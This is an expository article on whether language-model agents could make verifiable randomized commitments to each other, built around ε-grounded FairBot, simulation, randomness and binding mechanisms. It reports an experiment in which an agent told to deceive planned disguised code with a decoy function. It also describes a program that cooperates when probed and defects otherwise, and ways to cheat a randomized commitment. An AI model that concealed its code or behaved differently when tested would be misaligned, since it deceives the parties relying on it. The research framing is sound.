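# Whether language-model agents could make verifiable randomized commitments to one another

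## What an ε-grounded commitment is and what it asks of a language-model agent

An ε-grounded commitment is a policy for dealing with another party whose decision procedure one can run. With a small fixed probability, written ε (epsilon), the policy takes a set action, usually cooperation, regardless of the other party. Otherwise it runs the other party's procedure and responds to the resulting action. Game theorists devised the idea for computer programs that play on behalf of their owners. Without it, two programs that each wait for a simulation of the other would never finish.

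An agent built on a language model is also a program, though a large one with many parts: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its prompt, memory and tools, the settings that govern how it picks words, and the code around all of these. If two such agents could make ε-grounded commitments and check each other's, they could cooperate in one-off dealings where neither has a reputation to protect. The mathematics of the commitment is short, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions.

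### Program games

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice, and receive these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

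In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's source code as input, and its output becomes the player's action. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the solution concept "program equilibrium" in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual inspection makes "I cooperate if I can verify that you will" a well-defined strategy that a player can choose. Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because players can still submit programs that ignore their input, and two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

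The earliest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and anyone who submits a different program against it gets a payoff of at most 1. But the two players must write exactly the same code. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the Carnegie Mellon researcher Caspar Oesterheld observes that the scheme would break if one player added an extra space or swapped the rule's two clauses.

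Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. One family of programs searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. This works in theory because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation requires no proof, because a program can run the opponent and look at its output. Experience with small programs also favors simulation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that in a 2013 tournament of programs that read each other's source code, analysis of the opponent's code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it, and that the organizers of a successor tournament supplied a sandboxed tool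 for simulating the opponent.

### Two simulators that never halt, and the repair

The obvious simulating program runs its opponent with its own code as input and copies the resulting action. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But when two copies, A and B, play each other, A runs B with A as input, that run of B runs A with B as input, and so on without end. No run ever returns an action, however fast the hardware.

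Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the repair: cooperate outright with a small probability, and simulate only when that does not happen. The resulting program goes by the name ε-grounded FairBot. In the form that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives, lightly adapted, it reads:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
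        return Cooperate            (the grounding branch)
    return opponent(FairBot)        (simulate, then copy)
```

When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations starts as before, but each run now has probability ε of ending the chain and returning Cooperate. Each run above then copies that answer, all the way back to the top. The probability that the chain is still going after *k* runs is (1 − ε)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1 and always cooperate.

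Let *N* be the expected number of program runs in a chain, counting the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another that faces the same situation, so *N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 that is 20 runs. The interview also mentions (1 − ε)/ε, here 19, which counts only the nested runs. Each player's program goes through its own chain, so a whole game takes about 40 runs.

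Some chains run much longer than the average. At ε = 0.05, about one in a hundred is still unfinished after 90 runs. These long chains matter when there is a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that gives its simulation one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished by then. It would defect on a FairBot whose chain runs too long, even though it would otherwise cooperate. If the game ended in defection after 20 runs, players with ε = 0.05 would fail to cooperate 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power), although neither is designed to exploit the other.

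There is a shortcut for simple programs. Oesterheld suggests in the interview that an interpreter could recognise that it is running two FairBots and that every branch ends in cooperation, and skip the recursion. This is trivial for a three-line program. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be when each "run" is a language model working through a long prompt, and in that case each of the 20 runs would probably have to be paid for.

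The halting argument also holds when the players use different values of ε, or when only one of them has a grounding branch. If one has ε = 0.05 and the other has no such branch, the chain is about twice as long but still ends. Cooperation doesn't require both players to use this method either. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that FairBot and the proof-searching programs also cooperate with each other. The halting argument can fail, however, when a program has more than one opponent to simulate. With two opponents, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which Cooper and colleagues call "a hydra of simulations". The simulations are certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2, and at that value a defector in the two-player game above already does as well as a cooperator. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a program that first draws how deep its simulations may go and then passes on its random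 numbers with the earliest ones removed, so that the programs it simulates stop sooner. This method halts with or without a shared source of randomness, but without one it cannot sustain every outcome that program games allow in theory.

Tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. FairBot does the same within a single round. Its grounding branch replaces the first move, and it simulates the opponent's move instead of remembering it.

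### How large ε may be

A larger ε means shorter chains, and it also means more free cooperation for people who do not deserve it. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation with probability ε, when the grounding branch fires, and defection otherwise. It earns

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

The defector would have earned 3 by cooperating, so it earns less by defecting as long as ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.05, defecting earns it 1.2.

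That bound is too generous, because an opponent can also defect now and then. Take one that cooperates with probability *q* in every run, with a fresh and independent draw each time. FairBot's simulation samples one such draw, so FairBot cooperates with probability *p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The opponent's action in the real game is a separate draw, which the simulation neither sees nor influences. Working through the four cells of the payoff table gives an expected payoff of

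1 + 4*p* − *q* − *pq*,

and putting in the value of *p* turns this into

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

At *q* = 1 this equals 3. The curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is the best choice exactly when the slope at *q* = 1 is not negative. That slope is 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most 1/3. If ε is 0.4, just outside this range, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time earns 2.6 + 0.9 − 0.486 = 3.014, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating, though an opponent that always defects would earn only 2.6.

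| ε | Average runs per chain | Runs that suffice 99% of the time | Payoff of a constant defector | Opponent's best *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 90 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 44 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 12 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.60 | 0.83 |

The 2022 note gives a different ceiling, 2/3, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 in its payoffs and 5 in the table above. With a payoff of 4, defecting gains exactly one point whatever the other player does, so the *q*² term drops out, and an opponent that gains nothing from constant defection gains nothing from occasional defection either. With a payoff of 5, defecting gains two points against a cooperator and one against a defector. An opponent that defects only occasionally usually gains the two points, because FairBot is usually cooperating when it defects. Anyone using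 the commitment in a real setting therefore has to know the payoffs before choosing ε.

Still, a wide range of ε works. An agent that announces ε = 0.05 but takes the grounding branch 2% or 15% of the time has misdescribed itself, though the only harm is a longer or shorter chain. The two serious failures are an ε of zero on both sides, which brings back the endless regress, and an ε above 1/3, which exposes the agent to exploitation.

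### Randomized punishment

A program can also commit to harm. A randomized punishment is a commitment to impose a harm on the other side with a stated probability if it behaves in a specified way. Let *g* be what the other side gains by defiance, *H* the harm it would suffer and *p* the probability of punishment. A party that cares about its average payoff will comply if

*p* × *H* > *g*.

In the game above, defecting on a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the available punishment lowers the victim's payoff by 10, the probability must exceed 0.2.

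Many punishments can't be made larger or smaller, but imposing them with some probability lets the expected harm scale with the offence. A trading partner, for example, can cut off all future dealings or leave them alone, and a rule that cuts them off for every small infringement hurts both sides. If the punishment does a harm of 10, an offence worth 2 calls for a probability a little over 0.2, and an offence worth 0.5 for a little over 0.05. Oesterheld raises the underlying problem of proportion in the interview when he asks how hard one should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often, and he says game theory leaves such questions rather unclear.

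An agent can combine the two kinds of commitment. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other side and punishes with probability *p* if the simulated agent defies it. The agent does not check for defiance in a fraction ε of cases, so the condition becomes (1 − ε) × *p* × *H* > *g*. With ε = 0.05 and the numbers above, *p* must exceed about 0.211. Defying only some of the time does not help the other side here, because its expected gain and punishment shrink in the same proportion.

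Errors in the probability matter far more for punishment than for the grounding branch. A threat announced at 0.25 but carried out at 0.15 fails once the other side knows the true figure, because the expected penalty is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, below the 2 needed to deter. Punishment comes after the defiance has already happened, so a punisher that loses anything by punishing has a reason to claim that the draw came out "spare". A single act of mercy doesn't prove that it cheated, because an honest threat at 0.25 also ends in mercy three times out of four.

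The grounding branch has a milder version of the same problem. Against a constant defector, a player who takes that branch gets 0, while copying would have earned 1. Each side would therefore slightly prefer the other to be the one with a positive ε, and if both secretly set their own ε to zero, neither program halts.

### How a language model picks a token

In a program game, "with probability ε" is a line of code. In a language model, chance enters at a different place. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: for a token with logit *z*ᵢ,

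probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens and *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, a high one spreads it out. At zero the formula no longer applies, and the software simply takes the top token every time.

The draw uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The generator supplies a number in that interval, and the token whose segment contains the number comes next in the text. The same logits, temperature and seed give the same token, so in principle anyone who has all three can repeat the draw.

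Suppose an agent must write either COOPERATE or SIMULATE, and should choose COOPERATE with probability 0.05. The odds are 1 to 19, so at temperature 1 the logit for SIMULATE must be higher by the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. The probability depends on the agent's settings as well as its model and prompt, because sampling divides this gap by the temperature. With the same model and prompt, the agent would write COOPERATE about 0.3% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 19% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it would always write SIMULATE, so two of these agents would be back in the endless regress, even with the same weights and the same promise in the prompt.

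The formula has no term for the promise, so a prompt with a 5% target can move the logits only as far as training has taught the model to connect such a target with the right gap, and how far that is has to be measured. An agent that reasons in writing before it answers has also often made its choice before it reaches the word that states it. If it has just written that it will simulate this time, SIMULATE is almost certain to follow. The true probability of cooperating outright is then a sum over all the reasoning the agent might have produced, which can't be read from any single set of logits.

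An agent can avoid all this by leaving the draw to ordinary code. The program around the model generates a random number and takes the grounding branch if the number is below 0.05. This gives the right frequency, but the other side then has reason to doubt that code instead of the model.

### What the agent would have to supply

Language models already write the programs that play program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they write programs that read and respond to one another, and the best models score above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about the code of such games. In experiments of that kind, a short program is the player, and the rules of the game guarantee the conditions that the theory assumes. When the agent itself is the player, somebody has to provide those five guarantees.

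1. A source of chance with the stated probability. In the formal definition that Cooper and colleagues use, every program is deterministic and receives an endless sequence of random numbers as part of its input. An agent has its token sampler, or a generator that it calls as a tool.

2. A way to check the draw. A player in a program game does not choose its own random numbers, so there is nothing to check. An agent that controls its own seed can try several and keep the one it likes. Watching its behaviour is a slow remedy. A party that threatens to punish with probability 0.2 and never means to do it must let 14 acts of defiance pass before an honest run of such luck becomes less likely than one in twenty.

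3. The means to run the other agent. Source code is enough when the program is ten lines long. For a language-model agent the equivalent is everything that shapes its choice, from the weights to the contents of its memory, and its owner may regard much of that as secret. Cooper and colleagues mention a lighter arrangement in which the programs are prompts that humans write and the models interpret. Each side would then still need access to the model that does the interpreting.

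4. The same behaviour when simulated. The programs that Cooper and colleagues construct cannot tell whether they are in a simulation, because a simulated program receives inputs of the same form as a real one. That is a property of the design and does not come free with simulation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* contains a program of a few lines that tests whether its opponent looks at anything at all, cooperates if it does not, and defects on opponents that do. Anyone who probes it with a dummy opponent sees a cooperator.

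5. Something that ties the policy to the action. In a program game the payoffs are by definition a function of what the submitted programs return. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that decides its donations. Other charities could run that code and learn exactly what it would do. They would also have to know that the money goes where the code sends it.

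## The case for running the other agent

An agent that can run its counterpart doesn't need to understand it. Running a language model requires its inputs and some computing time, and produces an action of the same kind as the real one. The proof-searching programs described earlier would first have to prove something about billions of weights. Cooper and colleagues favour simulation largely for this reason.

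Simulation also doesn't depend on the other agent's exact wording, so a commitment based on simulated behaviour survives any edit that leaves the agent's choice unchanged. A commitment to cooperate only with an exact text would lapse at every edit, and developers constantly edit language-model agents by rewording prompts or replacing tools.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that would cooperate with anyone, and so appears to pass up an easy gain. Filan (2026), the host of the AXRP interview, counts this as a loss. Oesterheld answers that a strategic opponent might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and a program that tests how you treat unconditional cooperators. If you exploit the first, you fail the second's test. He also notes that a player who can run its opponent but not see its code could return "defect", without running anything, whenever the simulated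 opponent tries to run the player. If the opponent still cooperates, its cooperation doesn't depend on the player's.

### Prompts as programs

If the programs are prompts, as Cooper and colleagues suggest they could be, and both sides use the same model and settings, each side only has to send the other about a page of text. Suppose two firms' purchasing agents are deciding whether to share delivery forecasts, and one agent's prompt tells it to share if the other side would. A person can read that instruction, but the direct way to find out how often the model follows it is to run the prompt.

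*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) formalizes a similar idea for an attacker and a defender in cybersecurity. Each side's strategy is a prompt, its model turns the prompt into probabilities over actions, and the equilibrium is defined over prompts. But both sides choose simultaneously and from private information. In a program game, each side's model would also have to receive the other side's prompt as input.

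### Randomness that the simulator supplies

An ordinary program asks the computer for a random number whenever it needs one, and whoever runs the program can't choose the number. Cooper and colleagues' deterministic programs instead read their random numbers, each between 0 and 1, from the infinite list they receive as input. The list is random in the real game, but in a simulation the simulator supplies it. Oesterheld's 2022 note had already written FairBot in this form, using bits instead of numbers between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/32, for example, the program cooperates outright if its first five bits are all zero.

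The newer construction uses this control to place every simulated program at a chosen point in an imaginary repeated game. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so the program acts as if three rounds had already taken place. It reconstructs each round by running every player's program, including its own, on a shortened version of the list. The list starting at 0.02 gives the first round, because a program that receives it acts without simulating anyone. The lists starting at 0.88 and 0.31 give the second and third rounds. The program then applies its policy to the whole history, so it can follow a rule such as "punish whoever defected first", which FairBot can't do because it is given only its opponent's latest move.

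Reconstructing history this way takes many program runs if done naively, because each simulated program reconstructs its own history too. With two players, three rounds take 26 runs, and 19 rounds, the average at ε = 0.05, take more than a billion. Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. Each round has only one distinct run per player, so a program that stores its results needs 6 runs for three rounds and 38 for 19. Language-model agents could skip the duplicates only if repeating a run with the same inputs and seed always produced the same text.

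If all players receive the same list, these programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could get if the others punished it as severely as possible. Without a common list, each player simulates with its own numbers, so two players may disagree about whether a third has defected, and the programs can no longer sustain some of those outcomes.

In the version with a common list, each player also has a private one. A simulator doesn't have the other player's private list and must supply a different one. If the simulated program defects whenever the first number on its private list is below 0.1, the simulation shows defections at the wrong times. Cooper and colleagues deal with this through a special call, *apply\**, that runs another program and checks whether it reads its private list. The call returns the program's action if it doesn't, and a warning symbol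 instead if it does.

The other players can then punish any use of private randomness, whatever action it led to. Withholding the action also keeps the simulated players from falsely agreeing because they all react to the same private draw, when the real players' draws are independent. The call checks whether the program reads the list because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the list affects the output. Passing the list to another program without reading it doesn't trigger the warning.

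Filan objects in the interview that players may find this rule hard to agree on, since a player could reasonably regard its private numbers as its own business. Oesterheld agrees, but says this depends on how much harm private randomness can do. In many games it gives no advantage, so nobody needs to punish it. But if a thief picks one of twenty resources at random and the owners can stop the theft only by guarding the right one, any private draw is suspicious.

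A language-model agent uses random numbers for every token it samples at a temperature above zero. To apply the rule, the software that runs the simulation would have to generate the sampler's random numbers from the supplied seed and flag every other source of chance, such as the operating system's random generator or a web search whose results change. The software would miss small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware, because these occur without any request from the agent that it could flag.

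### A language-model version, step by step

Suppose two agents, A and B, both follow FairBot's rule with ε = 0.05. A's procedure is below, and B's is the same with the roles swapped.

1. The owners agree on a seed. Cooper and colleagues propose that each owner picks a random string of bits and that the programs combine the strings with XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If one owner picks uniformly at random, the other can't bias the result, provided that neither sees the other's string before choosing. A finite seed has a drawback, which is that the imaginary repeated game then has a last possible round. A program that knew it had reached that round would know it wasn't in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this too costly to exploit, and leave the question to future work.

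2. A's code draws the grounding coin. The seed expands into the list from the earlier example, and the code around A's model compares the first number, 0.62, with 0.05 before the model writes anything. A number below 0.05 would have made A cooperate at once. Inside a simulation, the simulated agent's code makes the same comparison, but the simulator has supplied the number.

3. A starts a copy of B. It needs B's weights, prompt, memory, tools, decoding settings and surrounding code. It passes the copy the seed's list without its first number, and a description of A in the place where B expects information about its counterpart. In the theory this description is A's full source code. A's weights would never fit into a prompt, so the practical equivalent is A's prompt and settings, the exact version of its model, and a tool that runs A on request.

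4. The copy of B makes a nested call. Its code compares 0.31 with 0.05, finds it too high, and uses the tool to start a copy of A, passing it a description of B and the list from 0.88 onwards. That copy starts another copy of B, whose list begins with 0.02, and this one cooperates without calling anyone. The real A has set off three simulated runs.

5. A's code reads the action from text. The simplest arrangement requires every answer to end with one of two agreed words. The two sides also need a rule for answers that break the format. Oesterheld's 2022 note allows a default outcome, such as defection, for programs that never halt, and the same default could cover a garbled reply. Where the real action is an email or a payment, they need a shared test of what counts as cooperation.

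6. A responds. If the rule is to copy B's action, ordinary code can do this without the model. A's model has work to do only when the response calls for judgement, for instance when the simulated B offers to share most of its forecast but leaves out one region.

In compact form:

```
A(B, list):
    if list[0] < 0.05:
        return COOPERATE
    reply = run B on (description of A, list[1], list[2], ...)
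    return the action stated in reply
```

Comparing a number with a threshold and finding an agreed word in a text are routine programming, but running the other agent seems to be the missing step. A brief search of preprints found no published system in which one language-model agent runs a copy of another before deciding how to treat it, and so none that sets the copy's seed or lets the copy start further runs. The search was too limited to rule such systems out. The closest work it found is *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, in which models write short programs that play the games.

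### What a simulation tells about an agent that randomizes

A simulation's usefulness depends on who controls the randomness. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors picks each move with equal probability, knowing those probabilities gives no advantage, but knowing its next move wins the game. A simulator with the real agent's exact seed and inputs could learn the agent's action, whereas one that has to supply its own seed gets a single sample of what the agent might do from each run, and can estimate the probabilities from many runs. Filan considers the second situation more realistic.

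Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, examine what a player gains by paying to learn another's probabilities. In their main example Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. Their payoffs, in thousands of dollars and with Alice's first, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
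| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

We can leave out the middle row for now. If Alice can't simulate the robot, it will defect when she trusts it, so she walks out. If she can pay 2 to simulate it and learn exactly what it will do, earlier work summarized by Kovařík and colleagues found an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob sometimes sends a defecting robot. This isn't ideal, but both do better than if she walks out.

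The gain disappears if Alice learns only the robot's probabilities. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it when she sees the figure. By the same reasoning, he can keep lowering the probability to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where trusting the robot earns her nothing on average. She then couldn't recover the cost of 2 for simulating, so she has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before acting, as Bob's robot in effect does, paying to learn its probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both.

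This is a serious objection to simulation as a source of information, but it applies less directly to a commitment. Alice's difficulty is that once she has the result, she does whatever is best for her, and Bob can count on that. Suppose that she instead binds herself to run the robot *k* times on independent seeds and to trust it only if it cooperates every time. A robot that cooperates with probability *q* then earns Bob, on average,

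*q*^*k* × (100 − 80*q*).

With a single run, as in FairBot, Bob does best at *q* = 0.625, earning 31.25 compared with 20 for full cooperation. Alice loses about 16. With four or more runs, Bob can do no better than always cooperate. Cooper and colleagues use the same device in a similar trust game where two runs are enough. Their program splits its list into odd and even entries to get two independent samples. The simulations can't multiply because the trusted player doesn't simulate anyone.

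The number of runs needed therefore depends on the payoffs, and one simulation may be too few even if the other side cannot cheat. The calculation also assumes that the runs are free and that Alice's rule is binding. If the runs cost money, she would rather skip them once she expects Bob to cooperate, which would give him a reason to defect. Bob therefore needs evidence that she follows her rule.

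Testing repeatedly for defection alone still takes far fewer runs than measuring the robot's probabilities. Estimating a cooperation rate near 83% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,400 runs. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice learns the exact probabilities from a single simulation, and leave repeated sampling to future work.

Paying to learn the robot's probabilities does help in some games. It helps in the full table above, which includes partial trust, as long as the robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially. If Bob lowered the robot's cooperation rate below about 88%, Alice would switch from full to partial trust, and his average payoff would fall from about 29 to about 12. He therefore has a reason to stop at about 88%, where full trust earns Alice about 6 on average. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot and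 occasionally one that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. Both gain if simulation costs little enough. The general result requires Bob's gain from full trust to be large compared with the other payoffs.

Simulation can also help when two players must first settle on the same venture and then trust each other within it. In the games Kovařík and colleagues analyse, both players would stay out without simulation. Simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that they prefer different ventures and that Bob loses enough when Alice walks out of one. The paper proves that determining whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as games grow. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is available, so Alice and Bob may still end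 up with no deal.

In some games, both sides do better if one learns only the probabilities of the other's actions, not the action itself. Suppose Bob must keep his share of the profits in an account with a password. If Alice can predict his robot's exact choices, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob won't deal with her. If she can learn only that the robot picks passwords at random, the money is safe and they can still cooperate. An owner who wants a language-model agent to be open to simulation therefore has a reason to keep some of its seeds private, even though Cooper and colleagues' warning symbol would flag the use of private seeds.

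## The case for exchanging short programs instead

Running another agent takes a lot of computing time and requires access to parts of it that its owner may want to keep secret. An agent could instead write a short program and commit to that rather than to its own network. The model does its reasoning when it writes the program. After that, the program determines the agent's action, and the other side has only a few lines of code to read or run.

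In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner argue for exchanging short programs because other players see only an agent's final actions when its policy sits in a network's activations or a long chain of reasoning. Code can be inspected and tested, and its properties can sometimes be proved. For example, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* states its results about small programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The results include the outcome when two particular proof-searching programs play each other, which earlier researchers had left open.

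The same paper calls it a strong assumption that each player sees the other's exact program, because outsiders may only be able to query a deployed model. A short program avoids this problem, since an agent can publish all of it without revealing the agent's own weights or prompt.

### A program of ten lines

Suppose that two firms' purchasing agents, A and B, are again deciding whether to share delivery forecasts, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above. Each uploads its forecast to a host, a computer that neither firm controls, together with a program that returns SHARE or WITHHOLD. A submits this one:

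```
EPSILON = 0.05
def decide(me, other):
    # the host provides draw() and run()
    number = draw()
    if number < EPSILON:
        return "SHARE"          # grounding branch
    reply = run(other, me)      # simulate the other program
    if reply == "SHARE":
        return "SHARE"
    return "WITHHOLD"
```

Here `me` and `other` are the texts of the two programs. The function `draw()` fetches a random number between 0 and 1 from the host, and `run(other, me)` starts the other program with the two texts swapped. Neither agent controls the random numbers, but they must either trust the host's generator or draw the numbers jointly.

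B's program follows the same rule, but B's agent wrote it differently and chose 0.10 as its threshold. One play could go like this:

1. The host starts A's program. It draws 0.41, which is above 0.05, and runs B's program.
2. This copy of B's program draws 0.73 and runs A's.
3. The copy of A's program draws 0.08. That would have been low enough for B's program, but not for A's, so it runs B's program again.
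4. The second copy of B's program draws 0.06 and returns SHARE. Each program above it copies the answer, and A's real program returns SHARE.
5. The host starts B's real program with new random numbers. It draws 0.03 and returns SHARE without simulating anyone.
6. The host releases each forecast to the other firm.

This play took five program runs. The average with these two thresholds is about 27 runs, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. With whole agents instead of short programs, each run would require running a language model.

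The host gives every run fresh numbers and doesn't reveal the run's depth in the chain, so that a program can't detect the real game and withhold only there. The host also needs a time limit for programs that never finish, and it treats their result as WITHHOLD.

If B's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, B's agent gains nothing by reading A's program before writing its own. As shown earlier, B's best reply when ε is below 1/3 is to share every time. The agents can therefore submit their programs in any order, as long as A can't replace its program afterwards.

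### Reading and writing strategic code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark, SPARC, to test whether language models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. It contains 239 programs from a public library that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They average 76 lines, and 85 of them use randomness. The model has to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers. In the "masked" version, they deleted the comments and replaced the class names so that a model couldn't recognise a famous strategy by name. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 88.0% on masked code. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string.

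Models did significantly worse on the programs that randomize. This may be partly because of how their answers were scored. A program that defects with probability 0.05 in each round completes ten rounds without defecting about 60% of the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe one ten-round run per program and mention no repeats. If each program was run only once, even a reader who understood such a program perfectly would be right only about 60% of the time.

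The benchmark also doesn't test ε, the number that matters most here. A's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator in both branches, so the right answer is "yes" whether ε is 0.05 or 0.5, even though the program is easy to exploit at 0.5.

An agent can run the other side's short program as often as it likes, so misreading one program in eight is less worrying than it would be if reading were the only check. B's agent could test A's program against one that always withholds, so that A's program shares only in its grounding branch. About 1,900 such games would measure a rate near 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point, and running them would take almost no computation.

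To see what programs language models write for themselves, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, rewrite their code over ten rounds. In each round the two programs played either a ten-move prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and lose two points whenever their opponent takes a coin of their colour. Before rewriting, each agent saw its opponent's previous code and the results so far. Some agents were told to maximize their score, others to maximize it cooperatively, and others to mislead the opponent when that was to their advantage. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

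The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much more than them. The cooperative agents lost a little to both other kinds. Programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents largely stopped doing this and responded to how the opponent had played. A one-off deal has no such history, so the commitment would have to rely entirely on the code.

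A smaller experiment had more encouraging results, but they don't show whether the programs cooperated because they compared code or because they copied each other's moves. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs in each pair independently. It was instructed to make them cooperate with code that resembled their own, with tit for tat as a suggested fallback. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases in which both had cooperated the round before.

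Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program with a grounding branch. The closest to simulation was written by a deceptive agent in the ninth round of a Coin Game. The agent had inferred from the opponent's previous code that the opponent always moved by a simple greedy rule. Its new program contains a copy of that rule, uses it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, and picks the move with the best result. The program receives the opponent's current code as an input but never runs or reads it, so it would have predicted wrongly if the opponent had just changed its rule. Other programs may have gone further, since this is the only one the paper prints in full, out of roughly 2,400 submitted if every pairing played ten times in both games.

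The same agent had planned in its notes to disguise what it was doing, with a decoy function that looked like an ordinary greedy rule, harmless names for the parts that look ahead, and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it then wrote has no decoy and no comments, and the look-ahead is plainly visible. The opponent never saw the notes and didn't need to, because the code alone determined the agent's moves.

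*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* draws the opposite conclusion from language models' skill with code. It argues that a practical entrant today would submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary. The program would then be "vestigial", and the players might as well exchange written descriptions of their strategies. This is a fair criticism of any program that calls a model. The other side would once again have to know which model is called, with what settings, and how it randomizes. A's ten-line program avoids this problem, but it can't make judgements, such as whether B's forecast is worth having.

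### What makes the program bind

In the example, the host already holds both forecasts. If it didn't, A's agent could submit its program, wait for B's forecast, and then withhold its own, so the program would be no more than a precise promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points to two further weaknesses of commitments to code: the other side may be unable to inspect all of it, and the owner may change it after the inspection. A published hash, a short fingerprint of a file, would expose any change, but the agent could still ignore the program and act on its own. To stop that, somebody else has to carry out the action for the agent or penalize it for deviating.

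A neutral server does the former when it holds the forecasts, or the only key to an account, and releases them as the programs direct. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, discuss a platform's similar power to forbid certain choices, which they consider feasible where the platform directly controls the interfaces, tools or resources that agents use, as when a trading venue bans certain types of order. Both sides have to trust whoever runs the server, though hosting two short programs is much less work than hosting two whole models.

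A smart contract reduces the need for that trust. It is a program on a blockchain, where many computers run the same code and agree on the result, so no single operator can alter it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats such a program as a plan that sets a player's action based on what the others do. The commitment is then as strong as the network's cryptography, and it can sustain cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. For the grounding branch, all the computers must use the same random number, or they won't agree on the result.

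Escrow leaves the agent free to act but makes defection expensive. A third party or a smart contract holds a deposit and pays it out by an agreed rule. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so it has no reason to defect if it would forfeit a deposit worth more than 2. If only half of all breaches are detected, the deposit has to be worth more than 4.

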